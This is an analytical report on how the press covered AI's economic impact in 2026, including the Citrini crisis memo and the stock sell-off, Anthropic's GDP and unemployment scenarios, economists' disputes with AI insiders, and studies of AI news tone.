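If companies invest that much more, or the government spends it, total demand stays the same. If neither does, the country has a deep recession in which output falls along with spending, so there is no ghost GDP. The memo combines these incompatible outcomes. Its economy shrinks for two quarters in 2027, yet a year later "the output is still there".

The growth models behind the 30% forecasts also start from AI that replaces people outright, but they assume that someone will buy whatever the economy produces. Citrini dropped that assumption and got a slump from much the same technology. Bloch's companion piece, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, kept the memo's format and premise but reached the opposite conclusion.

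### What fell on 23 February

The post that launched the memo drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, shared the memo with the words "And you think I'm bearish", according to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

But investors had other news to react to that Monday. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday, and on Saturday he announced new 15% tariffs. On Monday Anthropic published a post about using Claude to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Another new Anthropic tool, which looks for security flaws in software, was hurting cybersecurity companies. *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, a Bloomberg report by Vlastelica and Ford,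 also mentioned a warning about bankruptcies among software companies from Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*.

Individual shares help separate these causes. The figures below come from that report, the Associated Press story *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), and a LessWrong forum discussion of the memo, also called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

| | Fall on 23 February | Does the memo name it? | Other news about it |
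|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 16.4% | No | Disappointing drug trial |
| IBM | 13% | No | Anthropic's COBOL post |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | Anthropic's security tool |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | – |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | – |
| Mastercard | 5.8% | Yes | – |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | No | Snowstorm |
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | – | Tariffs, fears about AI |

A simple way to look for the memo's effect is to compare each company's fall with the market's. American Express fell 6.2 percentage points more than the market, DoorDash 5.6 and Mastercard 4.7. Tariffs might hurt all three a little by leaving shoppers with less to spend, but the memo is a much better explanation for why two card companies and a food-delivery app fell so sharply on the same day. Visa, Uber and several private credit firms that the memo names also fell by 4% or more.

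The memo explains much less of the fall in the whole market. If the companies in the memo made up 4% of the S&P 500 by value and lost 5% on average, they would account for 0.2 points of the index's 1.04-point fall. Fear could have spread from them to other shares, but it was already spreading before the memo came out. On 12 February, ten days earlier, the S&P 500 dropped 1.6% as investors sold companies that AI might hurt. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) called it the index's second-worst day since Thanksgiving. By the 15th, *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) was describing a sell-off that had spread well beyond software. Blaming the memo for Monday's fall because it came out the day before would also mean blaming Shumer's essay for the larger fall on the 12th, two days after he posted it on X.

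The timing on Monday also fits the theory poorly. The memo had been online since Sunday, yet the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose, according to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), written that day for the brokerage Interactive Brokers. Traders may have needed a few hours to read the 7,000-word memo, or they may have been reacting to something else. Overall, the memo probably caused most of the extra fall in the shares it names but only a small part of the market's fall.

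### Who blamed the memo

Reports published within two days of each other differed on how much the memo contributed to the sell-off. Choe's Associated Press story on Monday put tariffs first and AI second, and didn't mention the memo. CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* gave both causes and quoted an analyst who thought AI was the main one. DePorre (2026) called the memo "the primary reason for the tsunami of selling" in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, published on the investing site TheStreet.

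Bloomberg's first report used the ambiguous phrase "It began after". Two days after the fall, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this market dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", which is about the strongest claim the evidence supports. Lichtenberg's *People are getting fake news on their phones* (2026), in *Fortune*, said the memo had "seemingly sparked" the volatility.

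Retellings tended to link the memo to the market drop more firmly. Slashdot's *Viral Doomsday Report Lays Bare Wall Street's Deep Anxiety About AI Future*, based on a *Wall Street Journal* article, said the memo helped "trigger an 800-point drop in the Dow". GoLocalProv's *U.S.: Dow Plummets, It May Have Been Caused By One AI Warning*, from a local news site in Rhode Island, used "may" but suggested only one cause.

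The Dow's 800-point fall, the figure most often used to illustrate the memo's effect, overstates it because other news added to the fall. The drop was 1.66%, and it was larger than the S&P 500's largely because of IBM, according to a CNBC report that the blog juliachencoding copied in *Feb 23 2026*. IBM, which the memo doesn't mention, had its worst day on the stock market since 2000 after Anthropic's post about COBOL.

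### "A scenario, not a prediction"

The memo's preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and most of the longer reports repeated this description. *The Guardian*'s *‘A feedback loop with no brake’*, for example, quoted it in the body text, under a headline about how an "AI doomsday report shook US markets".

Readers who saw only headlines could more easily mistake Citrini's scenario for a forecast. The full headline of *Citrini research* (2026), on the investment news site Invezz, continues "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028", which is a dated prediction. *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026), a market summary, reported that Citrini had "indicated" that AI could lead to 10% unemployment, as if this were a research finding.

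*Fortune* was inconsistent in how it labeled the memo. Its first article, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), described the scenario as "fictional, hypothetical but scarily plausible" but also wrote that Citrini "forecasts" and "predicted" its events. In the full headline, van Geelen warns of "the 2028 AI crisis nobody sees coming", which implies that there will be one. A day later, Lichtenberg discussed the memo in the article about fake news, which was also unfair because the memo was labeled as a scenario.

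The first article also included a reassuring forecast. Deutsche Bank's research institute had asked an AI tool about the future of work, and it answered that AI would eliminate 92 million jobs by 2030 while 170 million new ones appeared. The World Economic Forum had published the same numbers in January 2025, drawing on a survey of employers, but as estimates of the effect of all major changes in the labour market, including ageing populations and the shift to green energy. The tool was most likely repeating these estimates, which *Fortune* presented as a new AI forecast.

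Van Geelen and Shah made the memo's label harder to take at face value. They wanted readers to be ready for "left tail risks", an investor's term for unlikely but very bad outcomes, but never gave the odds. Van Geelen had been warning of a white-collar recession since at least April 2025. The day after the sell-off, Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that Shah was calling for a tax on windfall gains from AI and describing how companies might cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. People don't usually propose a new tax to deal with something they think very unlikely. Shah also invests for a living, so readers would have wanted to know whether his firm stood to gain if shares of the companies in the memo fell.

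### Citadel, Krugman and other critics

Some responses were little more than insults. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "science fiction". An analyst at the broker Saxo called it "Doomsday porn", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026).

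On 24 February, Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms on Wall Street, published the most detailed reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the strategist Frank Flight. It begins with job advertisements for software engineers, which were up 11% on a year earlier. The share of Americans using AI at work every day was also fairly stable. These are useful facts about February 2026, but in the memo, advertisements for software jobs don't fall sharply until November. Lichtenberg (2026) obscured this problem in *Fortune*'s account of the reply, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, by writing that Citrini thought software jobs were "currently collapsing". According to a note at the end, the magazine's journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article.

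Flight's second argument is about computing power. If companies tried to automate office work quickly, they would need far more chips and electricity, which would push up the price of AI. Once AI cost more than a person for a given task, companies would stop replacing people. The growth models include bottlenecks like this, and leaving it out is a real gap in the memo. But in the memo, a $200-a-month AI agent does the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match that salary, so rising prices would take a long time to stop companies from replacing people.

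Citadel also argued that the scenario breaks the rules of accounting, because measured output can't keep rising while total spending collapses. This is a good objection to ghost GDP, but it doesn't rule out a recession in which output and spending both fall. Flight goes too far in concluding that a lasting slump would require machines to replace nearly all human labour, since unemployment reached 10% in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI.

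The firm's own figures support a better criticism. It put investment in AI at $650 billion a year, about 2% of American GDP. In the memo, the largest technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres in 2027, or $600–800 billion a year. By then AI has taken over much of the country's office work, yet the AI companies are building hardly any faster than in 2026. A boom on the scale Citrini describes would surely involve much more construction, and that spending would replace some of what consumers cut.

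In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the affair to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners who took it for news of a Martian invasion. He argued that people were already on edge in both cases. He blamed the tariffs and the prospect of a war with Iran, and said only that the memo "may have played a role" in Monday's fall. The comparison fits even better than he suggested, because media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938.

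Krugman was "quite sure" that the memo's macroeconomics was wrong. Streaming destroyed video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession, and he couldn't think of any technology that had caused a crisis by disrupting industries. He argued that when AI makes some things cheaper, people have more to spend on others. The one exception he allowed was if the people and companies that lost out were deeply in debt and cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he saw no evidence for this. He didn't discuss the memo's two long sections on such debts, although they most needed an answer from an economist of his standing.

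In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics blogger Noah Smith separated two claims that most reports conflated. He took no position on the first, that AI will ruin certain companies and jobs. He considered the second, that this will crash the economy, unlikely, and complained that without an explicit model nobody could see why Citrini expected it. He also doubted that the memo had told investors anything new. Analysts who cover Visa had presumably thought about AI before, so Smith suspected that traders had simply panicked and sold the stocks the memo named.

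Bank of America's economist Claudio Irigoyen offered a similar explanation, comparing the sell-off to a bank run that starts with a false rumour. If you expect everyone else to sell, it makes sense to sell first, even if you think the rumour is nonsense. This explains the pattern in individual shares well, but it doesn't show whether the rumour is false. The bank relied on what it called "sound economic theory" for that.

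Two governors of the Federal Reserve spoke about AI and jobs on 24 February. Christopher Waller thought Citrini's memo overstated the effect on employment. Lisa Cook warned that interest-rate cuts might not cure unemployment caused by AI. The Fed is also powerless in the memo, but for the opposite reason. Cook imagined a boom in which extra spending would only push up prices, while in the memo people spend too little and prices fall, which is when cheaper borrowing helps most.

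### Those who thought it was right

Albert Edwards, a strategist at the French bank Société Générale known for gloomy and unusual views, thought the memo was too optimistic about the date. "It's here right now!" he wrote on the day of the sell-off. But his evidence was that high prices and weak incomes had left American consumers "running on fumes". He traced this problem to companies' profit margins, and it began before AI could replace many workers. Laks Ganapathi, who runs the research firm Unicus, said she had published a similar scenario in January.

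The best defence of the memo came from a LessWrong commenter, who argued that the government could prevent the crash by sending people money, but that investors should still care about the chance that it would act too late. Even if that chance is only 5%, someone whose savings are in mortgages or private credit has a reason to think about it. This argument treats the memo as it was presented, as a warning about a tail risk. But the memo's lack of a probability matters a lot, because a 5% risk and a 50% risk call for very different portfolios.

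Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* criticized the memo at first, but later in the week he wrote about a historical parallel. In Britain during the early Industrial Revolution, output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, which economists call Engels' pause. This supports the memo's claim that workers can miss out on a boom, but it counts against the crash it describes, because the British economy kept growing.

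### Block cuts 40% of its staff

On 26 February, Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, announced that it would cut 40% of its staff. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he told shareholders. Block's shares rose by nearly 14% the next day.

Shumer called it one of the first major examples of AI causing layoffs and told people on X to reconsider if they thought it wouldn't happen to them. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg wrote that the viral essays "seemed to become reality", but he also gave many paragraphs to banks and executives who disagreed.

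The announcement matches the memo's first step, in which companies lay people off and investors reward them. Hardly any critics had disputed that step. They doubted that layoffs would lead to more layoffs until the economy collapsed, and one company's decision can't test that. The cause of the cuts is also less certain than the headlines implied, since the explanation came from Dorsey. A chief executive who has hired too many people has an incentive to attribute layoffs to new technology, especially when the share price rises 14% in response.

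### The two essays at the end of 2026

AI has kept improving about as fast as either essay's argument required. In the memo, agents in June 2028 handle research tasks that would take a person many weeks. If the trend in METR's tests continues, the best public models will by then succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Shumer was right that people who had last tried a chatbot in 2024 had a badly outdated view of AI.

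The job market has moved much more slowly. In the spring of 2020, American unemployment rose from 3.5% to almost 15% in two months. In June 2026, four months after Shumer's comparison, it was 4.2%, slightly lower than when Citadel replied to the memo. It would have to rise a quarter of a percentage point a month for two years to reach 10.2% by Citrini's date. White-collar employment has shrunk, but mostly because companies are hiring less.

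Neither essay's forecast period has ended, since Shumer's range extends to 2031 and the memo's recession begins only in 2027. But the memo's first step is already behind schedule. In the memo, companies lay off enough people during 2026 to lift profits across the stock market, whereas actual layoffs that summer were no higher than before the pandemic.

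## Anthropic's economic scenarios and the dispute between AI insiders and economists

Noah Smith had complained that without an explicit model nobody could see why Citrini expected a crash. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published such a model, along with a website where anyone can change the assumptions and see the effect on the American economy by 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* to work out three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. They assign no probabilities and write that the scenarios "are not predictions". Several headlines focused on the extreme scenario's growth rate of 15% a year by 2030.

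The scenarios cover most of the range of forecasts that had already been in the news. Korinek and colleagues compare the modest scenario with Acemoglu's estimate, the substantial one with the 2023 forecasts from Goldman Sachs and other financial and consulting firms, and the extreme one with Epoch AI's model and *AI 2027*. The same equations can therefore show what each camp has to assume.

### Turning AI's abilities into output

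The model treats the economy's work as a large collection of tasks. For 2030, Korinek and colleagues choose what share of those tasks AI can affect (its reach), how often people use it for them, and how much it raises productivity each time. To a first approximation, the productivity of the whole economy then rises by

0.6 × reach × use × gain,

where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. This is the theorem behind Acemoglu's estimate, with different inputs. The gain is on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.8 means that productivity on a task more than doubles. In the extreme scenario the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about 14%, and the full model gives 13.4%.

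The dollar totals below, in 2025 prices, come from the website that accompanies the paper, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
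| GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the latest year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises by much more than productivity because AI that works on its own needs chips, data centres and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the country ends up with 56% more capital than it would have without AI. Nobody has measured how readily investors would supply that capital. When Korinek and colleagues try other values for this, GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21% to 43% higher than without AI, or about $41 trillion to $48 trillion. The figure of $44.4 trillion is therefore more precise than the model justifies.

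The 15% is also easy to misread, because it is growth for only the year to January 2030. The three scenarios barely differ until the end of 2027. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 40% in total between mid-2026 and 2030, an average of about 10% a year.

Even 15% growth is only half the usual threshold for explosive growth, and this model cannot produce a singularity. In the model, a bigger economy funds more research, but this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because ideas get harder to find and take years to build up. Korinek and colleagues think this estimate is probably a lower bound. The model includes self-improving AI only as an assumption about how capable AI becomes.

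### Why electricians gain and office workers lose

AI in this model affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. What happens to everyone else follows from Charles Jones's argument about weak links, that whatever stays slow limits the whole. The paper assumes that tasks depend on one another fairly closely. If nobody changes jobs, that assumption implies

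output = 1 / (share of A / level of A + share of B / level of B),

where A and B are two kinds of work and today's levels are all 1. Suppose each is half of the economy and AI raises A tenfold. Output becomes 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1.82. If AI raises A a hundredfold, output is 1.98, and it can never reach 2.

To grow beyond that, the economy needs more of B. Employers of electricians, builders and carers offer higher pay and hire former office workers. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work are 34% higher than they would be without AI, while cognitive workers earn 11.5% less.

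Unemployment rises because pay adjusts slowly. Pay in cognitive jobs closes half the remaining gap to its new level each year, and in the meantime employers want fewer workers at the going wage and lay some off. The extreme scenario also assumes that a laid-off office worker's search outside cognitive work is only 4% as effective as a search within it, compared with 17% in normal times. As a result, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But economists don't agree on how fast pay adjusts. If it adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI. If pay hardly moved, 24% of them would be unemployed.

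Workers as a whole earn about what they would have earned anyway, because their share of income falls from 60% to 45% while the economy becomes 32% larger (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The owners of capital get the entire gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the cognitive workers' losses. They add that transfers on that scale in response to a new technology have no precedent.

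Anthropic's model cannot produce the crash Citrini describes, because it leaves out the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and so cause more layoffs. It also leaves out recessions, capable robots and catastrophes. Dario Amodei has warned of 10–20% unemployment, but in his own company's model unemployment reaches only the bottom of that range, and only in the extreme scenario.

### From three scenarios to one number

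Most of the larger outlets described all three scenarios. Brown (2026), in the Axios article *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, gave GDP figures for each and listed what the model omits. Nolan (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, explained that the model calculates what the economy could produce but does not account for whether anyone could afford to buy it. The Chinese business outlet Yicai asked in its headline whether programmers would become electricians, but its article gave numbers for every scenario. *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*, in India's Open Magazine, also named all three, though "warns" makes hypothetical scenarios sound like a forecast.

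NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact…* (2026) described only the mildest and most extreme scenarios, a "gentle boost" and an economy in which nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI. It was otherwise careful, and reported that the study doesn't predict which outcome is more likely. But it left out the middle scenario, which is closest to what banks and consultancies had forecast and to what most Americans in Anthropic's survey seemed to expect. In that scenario, the economy grows by 5.4%, faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7% in 1999), without anything like mass unemployment.

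Headline writers preferred the extreme scenario. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) kept the "could", and its summary mentioned that the scenarios start from "barely perceptible". The headline of Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* went on to say "the economy gets 32% richer while workers get left behind". The article itself gave all three scenarios and stated twice that Anthropic wasn't predicting them. The headline is also wrong about workers outside offices, whose pay in that scenario rises about as much as the economy does.

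Anthropic's wording caused some of the confusion. According to its website, AI in the extreme scenario is better than people at most knowledge work and "does nearly all of them autonomously". Nolan paraphrased this as AI that "does almost all of it autonomously", which suggests that hardly any office work is left for people. In the model, AI can do about 80% of cognitive work, but people use it for only 60% of that, so they still do roughly half of all cognitive work without it. AI does 90% of the rest on its own.

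On the website, knowledge workers' wages also fall "by more than 10% by 2030", a figure Tom's Guide repeated. That fall is relative to a world without AI, where their pay would have risen by about 6% since mid-2026. The fall from their actual mid-2026 pay is closer to 6%.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* reported the highest unemployment rate, nearly 30%. That figure comes from the website's calculator with every setting at its most extreme, and isn't part of any of the three scenarios. A reader who compared three articles could therefore find three correct unemployment rates: 12% for all workers, 18% for cognitive workers, and nearly 30% for settings nobody had proposed as a scenario.

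In October, the business site EconoTimes published two short articles that show how a projection can be reported without its assumptions. The first, *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario*, named the scenario in the headline and gave the GDP totals for the other two scenarios. It didn't mention that GDP would reach about $33.6 trillion without AI, so readers couldn't tell that AI accounted for $10.9 trillion of the $44.4 trillion.

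EconoTimes published *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* eight days later. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, had argued that this could happen under "singularity-like conditions", and had called the prospect outlandish. The headline left out both qualifications. The article didn't mention the model, although the number almost certainly comes from it. Clark's phrase also doesn't fit the model well, because the model has no singularity.

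Clark expects something much less dramatic. He told NPR that the technology would keep improving very fast but would "make its way into the economy more slowly". In an earlier interview with Tyler Cowen, he had predicted growth of 3–5%, whereas reaching $44 trillion by 2030 would take about 10% a year. The "could" in the headline refers to an outcome Clark can barely imagine, but the word can also describe what a speaker expects.

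### Economists who work for AI companies

Reporters used to be able to balance a technologist from an AI company with an economist from a university, but Korinek now runs Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, and Jones, the Stanford economist, helped build the company's model. Brown quoted two Anthropic economists, and NPR quoted Korinek and Clark. Both outlets gave their sources' affiliations, but neither quoted anyone from outside the company.

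Although an employer may influence what its economists find, nothing in the Anthropic model suggests that Jones changed his mind to suit the company. In a seminar at the Hoover Institution (2025) in October 2025, he asked whether bottlenecks "sharply limit" the chance of faster growth, and whether the world was spending far too little on AI's dangers, including existential risk. The Anthropic model still includes the bottlenecks, and it makes more cautious assumptions about automated research than the model with a singularity that he had published with Aghion years earlier.

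Employers can also influence economists more subtly, through the choice of what to study. The night before the model came out, three Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the odds above 10% within a decade. Gizmodo mocked the model for leaving that outcome out. Such omissions are normal in economics, and the paper discloses this one, but it means the worst result on the company's website is a very rich country with high unemployment. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a chart showing 15% growth could help a company in that position.

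However, the results for workers are hardly flattering, and anyone can rerun the model with other inputs. Anthropic also sent a draft to outside economists, including Acemoglu, and summarised their objections on its website alongside its own charts, which few companies do. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others felt that the modest one understated what was already visible in the data, and more than one suspected that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and colleagues state that their views aren't necessarily Anthropic's and that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant.

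### Below 3%, or up to 30%

A reporter cannot use the model to determine which scenario is likely, and forecasters disagree enormously on that question. Cunningham divided the forecasts in his collection between "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Matt Clancy, the skeptic in Asterisk's 2023 debate, writes in the magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) that nearly all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while nearly all the insiders expect much more, up to 30.

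The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas give examples of insiders' predictions about growth. Amodei told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that AI could push growth to roughly 10–15% a year, about the rate in his company's extreme scenario. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas take "doublings" to mean growth of 100% a year, but the quoted words don't give a period, and two doublings in a decade would require only 15% a year.

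AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) estimates the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. The gap is so large mainly because 30% growth compounds quickly.

The two groups also overlap more than they appear to on a chart. One of the forecasts in Cunningham's collection, an extra 2.8 points a year, comes from a 2023 article that Korinek wrote with two other economists. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter asking for more research into an economic transformation they called "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The signers included Acemoglu and Krugman, according to Nolan, even though reporters would probably have gone to either of them for a skeptical view.

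### How AI could be astonishing and growth 4–5%

Moll and Imas posted their essay on the day Anthropic released its model. They disagree with the insiders about AI's effect on growth, not about AI itself. They call themselves "extremely bullish" and think the explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they doubt that it will turn into double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years. The equations aren't in dispute either, since Moll had read a draft of the Anthropic paper, whose treatment of capital comes from his own work.

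They start by asking readers how much richer they expect the country to be in 15 years. Someone who says twice as rich is predicting growth of 4.7% a year. The extreme scenario's 15.4% is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to almost exactly 16.6% a year in ordinary terms. At that rate, the country would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, but they think it needs five things at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to make it. Cyberattacks by AI must not destroy too much of value. AI has to automate research so well that technological progress speeds up dramatically.

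The condition about spending is essentially the cost disease that Harford described, and it best explains how remarkable AI could coexist with fairly ordinary growth. GDP growth is the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by spending. Suppose AI-made goods take 30% of spending and their output grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. The economy then grows by 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 2 = 16.4%. But AI also makes those goods cheaper. If their prices fall so far that they take only 5% of spending, the same 50% growth in their output gives overall growth of 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 2 = 4.4%. The rest of the money goes to things AI can't easily multiply, such as land, messy physical jobs and services people want from another person.

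Based on Anthropic's model, explosive growth may not require all five conditions. Growth in its extreme scenario reaches 15% even though research adds almost nothing by 2030. The scenario requires very fast adoption, with AI's share of the economy's work rising from about 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% in under four years, and it assumes that people will buy the output. The conditions may also be met together, because an AI good enough to automate research could probably help design robots that would speed up automation everywhere else. Moll and Imas have the stronger case for the next few years, when factories, permits and habits can't change much, but their case is weaker by the late 2030s.

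They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a fair test of the boldest claims, but they would still win if growth reached 14%, three times their own baseline.

Moll and Imas also suspect that AI insiders expect so much because they see everything around them changing quickly and assume the rest of the economy is like that. Moll compares this with Germany in 2022, when, as Nolan reports, people in industry made the same mistake about the gas crisis. This plausibly explains how insiders could be wrong, but it doesn't show that they are.

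Nolan gave the essay a good deal of space, under the heading "Not so fast", but left out both the 4–5% and the authors' enthusiasm about AI. *Fortune*'s readers could easily have concluded that the authors think AI is overrated. Nolan sided with the slower view, partly because an index from the payments company Ramp showed the share of businesses paying for AI rising by only 0.4 points in August, to 56.1%. But the index counts customers, while growth depends on how much of their work those customers do with AI, which can rise sharply even if the number of customers doesn't change.

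### What people say when someone asks all of them

The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the Chicago Fed study, has been comparing these groups since 2022. That year it asked 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. Asterisk reports that the median superforecaster answered 5% and the median AI expert 25%. The participants then read one another's arguments, and the institute offered rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' was still 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise their opponents' case, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

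Clancy thinks the dispute persists because the arguments on both sides are weak, so people sensibly keep their existing beliefs. He points to Jones and Tonetti's growth model, in which growth rises toward infinity under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. Such a model helps people see what they disagree about, but gives neither side much reason to change its mind.

In the newer study by Karger and colleagues, employees of AI companies gave the same median forecast as every other group, growth of 2.5% a year, which makes it harder to divide forecasters into two camps. Cunningham's insiders are people who published a forecast, and people who expect growth of 2.5% rarely write long essays arguing for it. The typical employee may never have expected 15%, and reporters who write that "AI insiders" expect explosive growth are describing the best-known ones. Part of the difference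 comes from the dates, since the survey asked about 2030 and many of the bold forecasts are about the following decade.

The median also leaves out the 14% chance the economists gave to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could bring much faster growth and greater inequality. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) added that the average economist put 61% on progress that was at least "moderate", with AI doing work that takes a skilled person days. So the economists generally thought AI would probably become very capable, but still forecast growth close to its normal rate.

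Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* presented the study to investors as a relief from a debate "dominated by extremes". That is a fair use of the study, but the headline states the surveyed economists' opinions as fact and omits that they saw about a one-in-seven chance of an extreme outcome.

### Track records

Comparing past forecasts with results is one way to choose between the groups. When the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, having expected too little progress. AI experts were closer but also too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that level by July. Todd, who was bolder than most, had predicted that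 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but it reached 94% in September.

This is good evidence about whom to ask what AI will be able to do next year, but much weaker evidence about growth. The companies' $100 billion in revenue is about 0.3% of the American economy, and their customers might otherwise have spent the money on something else. No forecast of growth above 10% has reached its target date, so nobody has a track record on that question. Amodei was roughly right about how much code AI would write at Anthropic but too optimistic about the other firms, which growth depends on.

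The main formula in Anthropic's model gives an idea of how much it matters how often people use AI. Suppose the boldest forecasters are right about AI itself, so that reach and gain are at their extreme values, but people use it only as often as in the modest scenario. Productivity then rises by about 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048, or 5%, instead of 14%. People who agree about how AI will perform on every benchmark could therefore still make productivity forecasts that differ about threefold.

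The record does count against the lowest growth forecasts, because many use old estimates of what AI can do. Even the modest scenario assumes AI will help no more with each task in 2030 than it did in mid-2026, which is hard to believe after the year Todd described. And 5% is more than the 3.1% productivity gain in the substantial scenario, even with people using AI for only a fifth of what it could do.

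## What studies of AI news find about tone and sources

Claims such as the 47% figure, the "white-collar bloodbath" and the Dallas Fed's extinction line are well known because they spread so widely, which makes them a poor guide to everyday reporting on AI. Media researchers study everyday reporting with content analysis, which means gathering every article that meets a fixed rule, answering the same questions about each one and counting the answers. They find that AI news is generally much less dramatic than these claims, with much of it about new products, companies' plans and AI's practical faults.

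### Five articles out of 208

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined AI coverage in the American dailies *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT came out. They kept only the 208 articles that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded these by hand, recording 40 things about each, including whether it mainly stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks and whom it quoted. In a test on some of the same articles, the students' answers mostly agreed.

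Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. The most common drawback, which came up in just over half of them, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles (2.4%) mentioned the fear of mass job losses, which surprised Vicsek and colleagues because that fear had been prominent in the 2010s. A few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and articles that used them tended to treat them as hype.

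Hannes Cools, Baldwin Van Gorp and Michael Opgenhaffen found that work was one of the most prominent topics in articles on AI and automation in the *Times* and the *Post* between 1985 and 2020. But an article about work can describe a warehouse robot or a hiring tool without predicting anything about employment.

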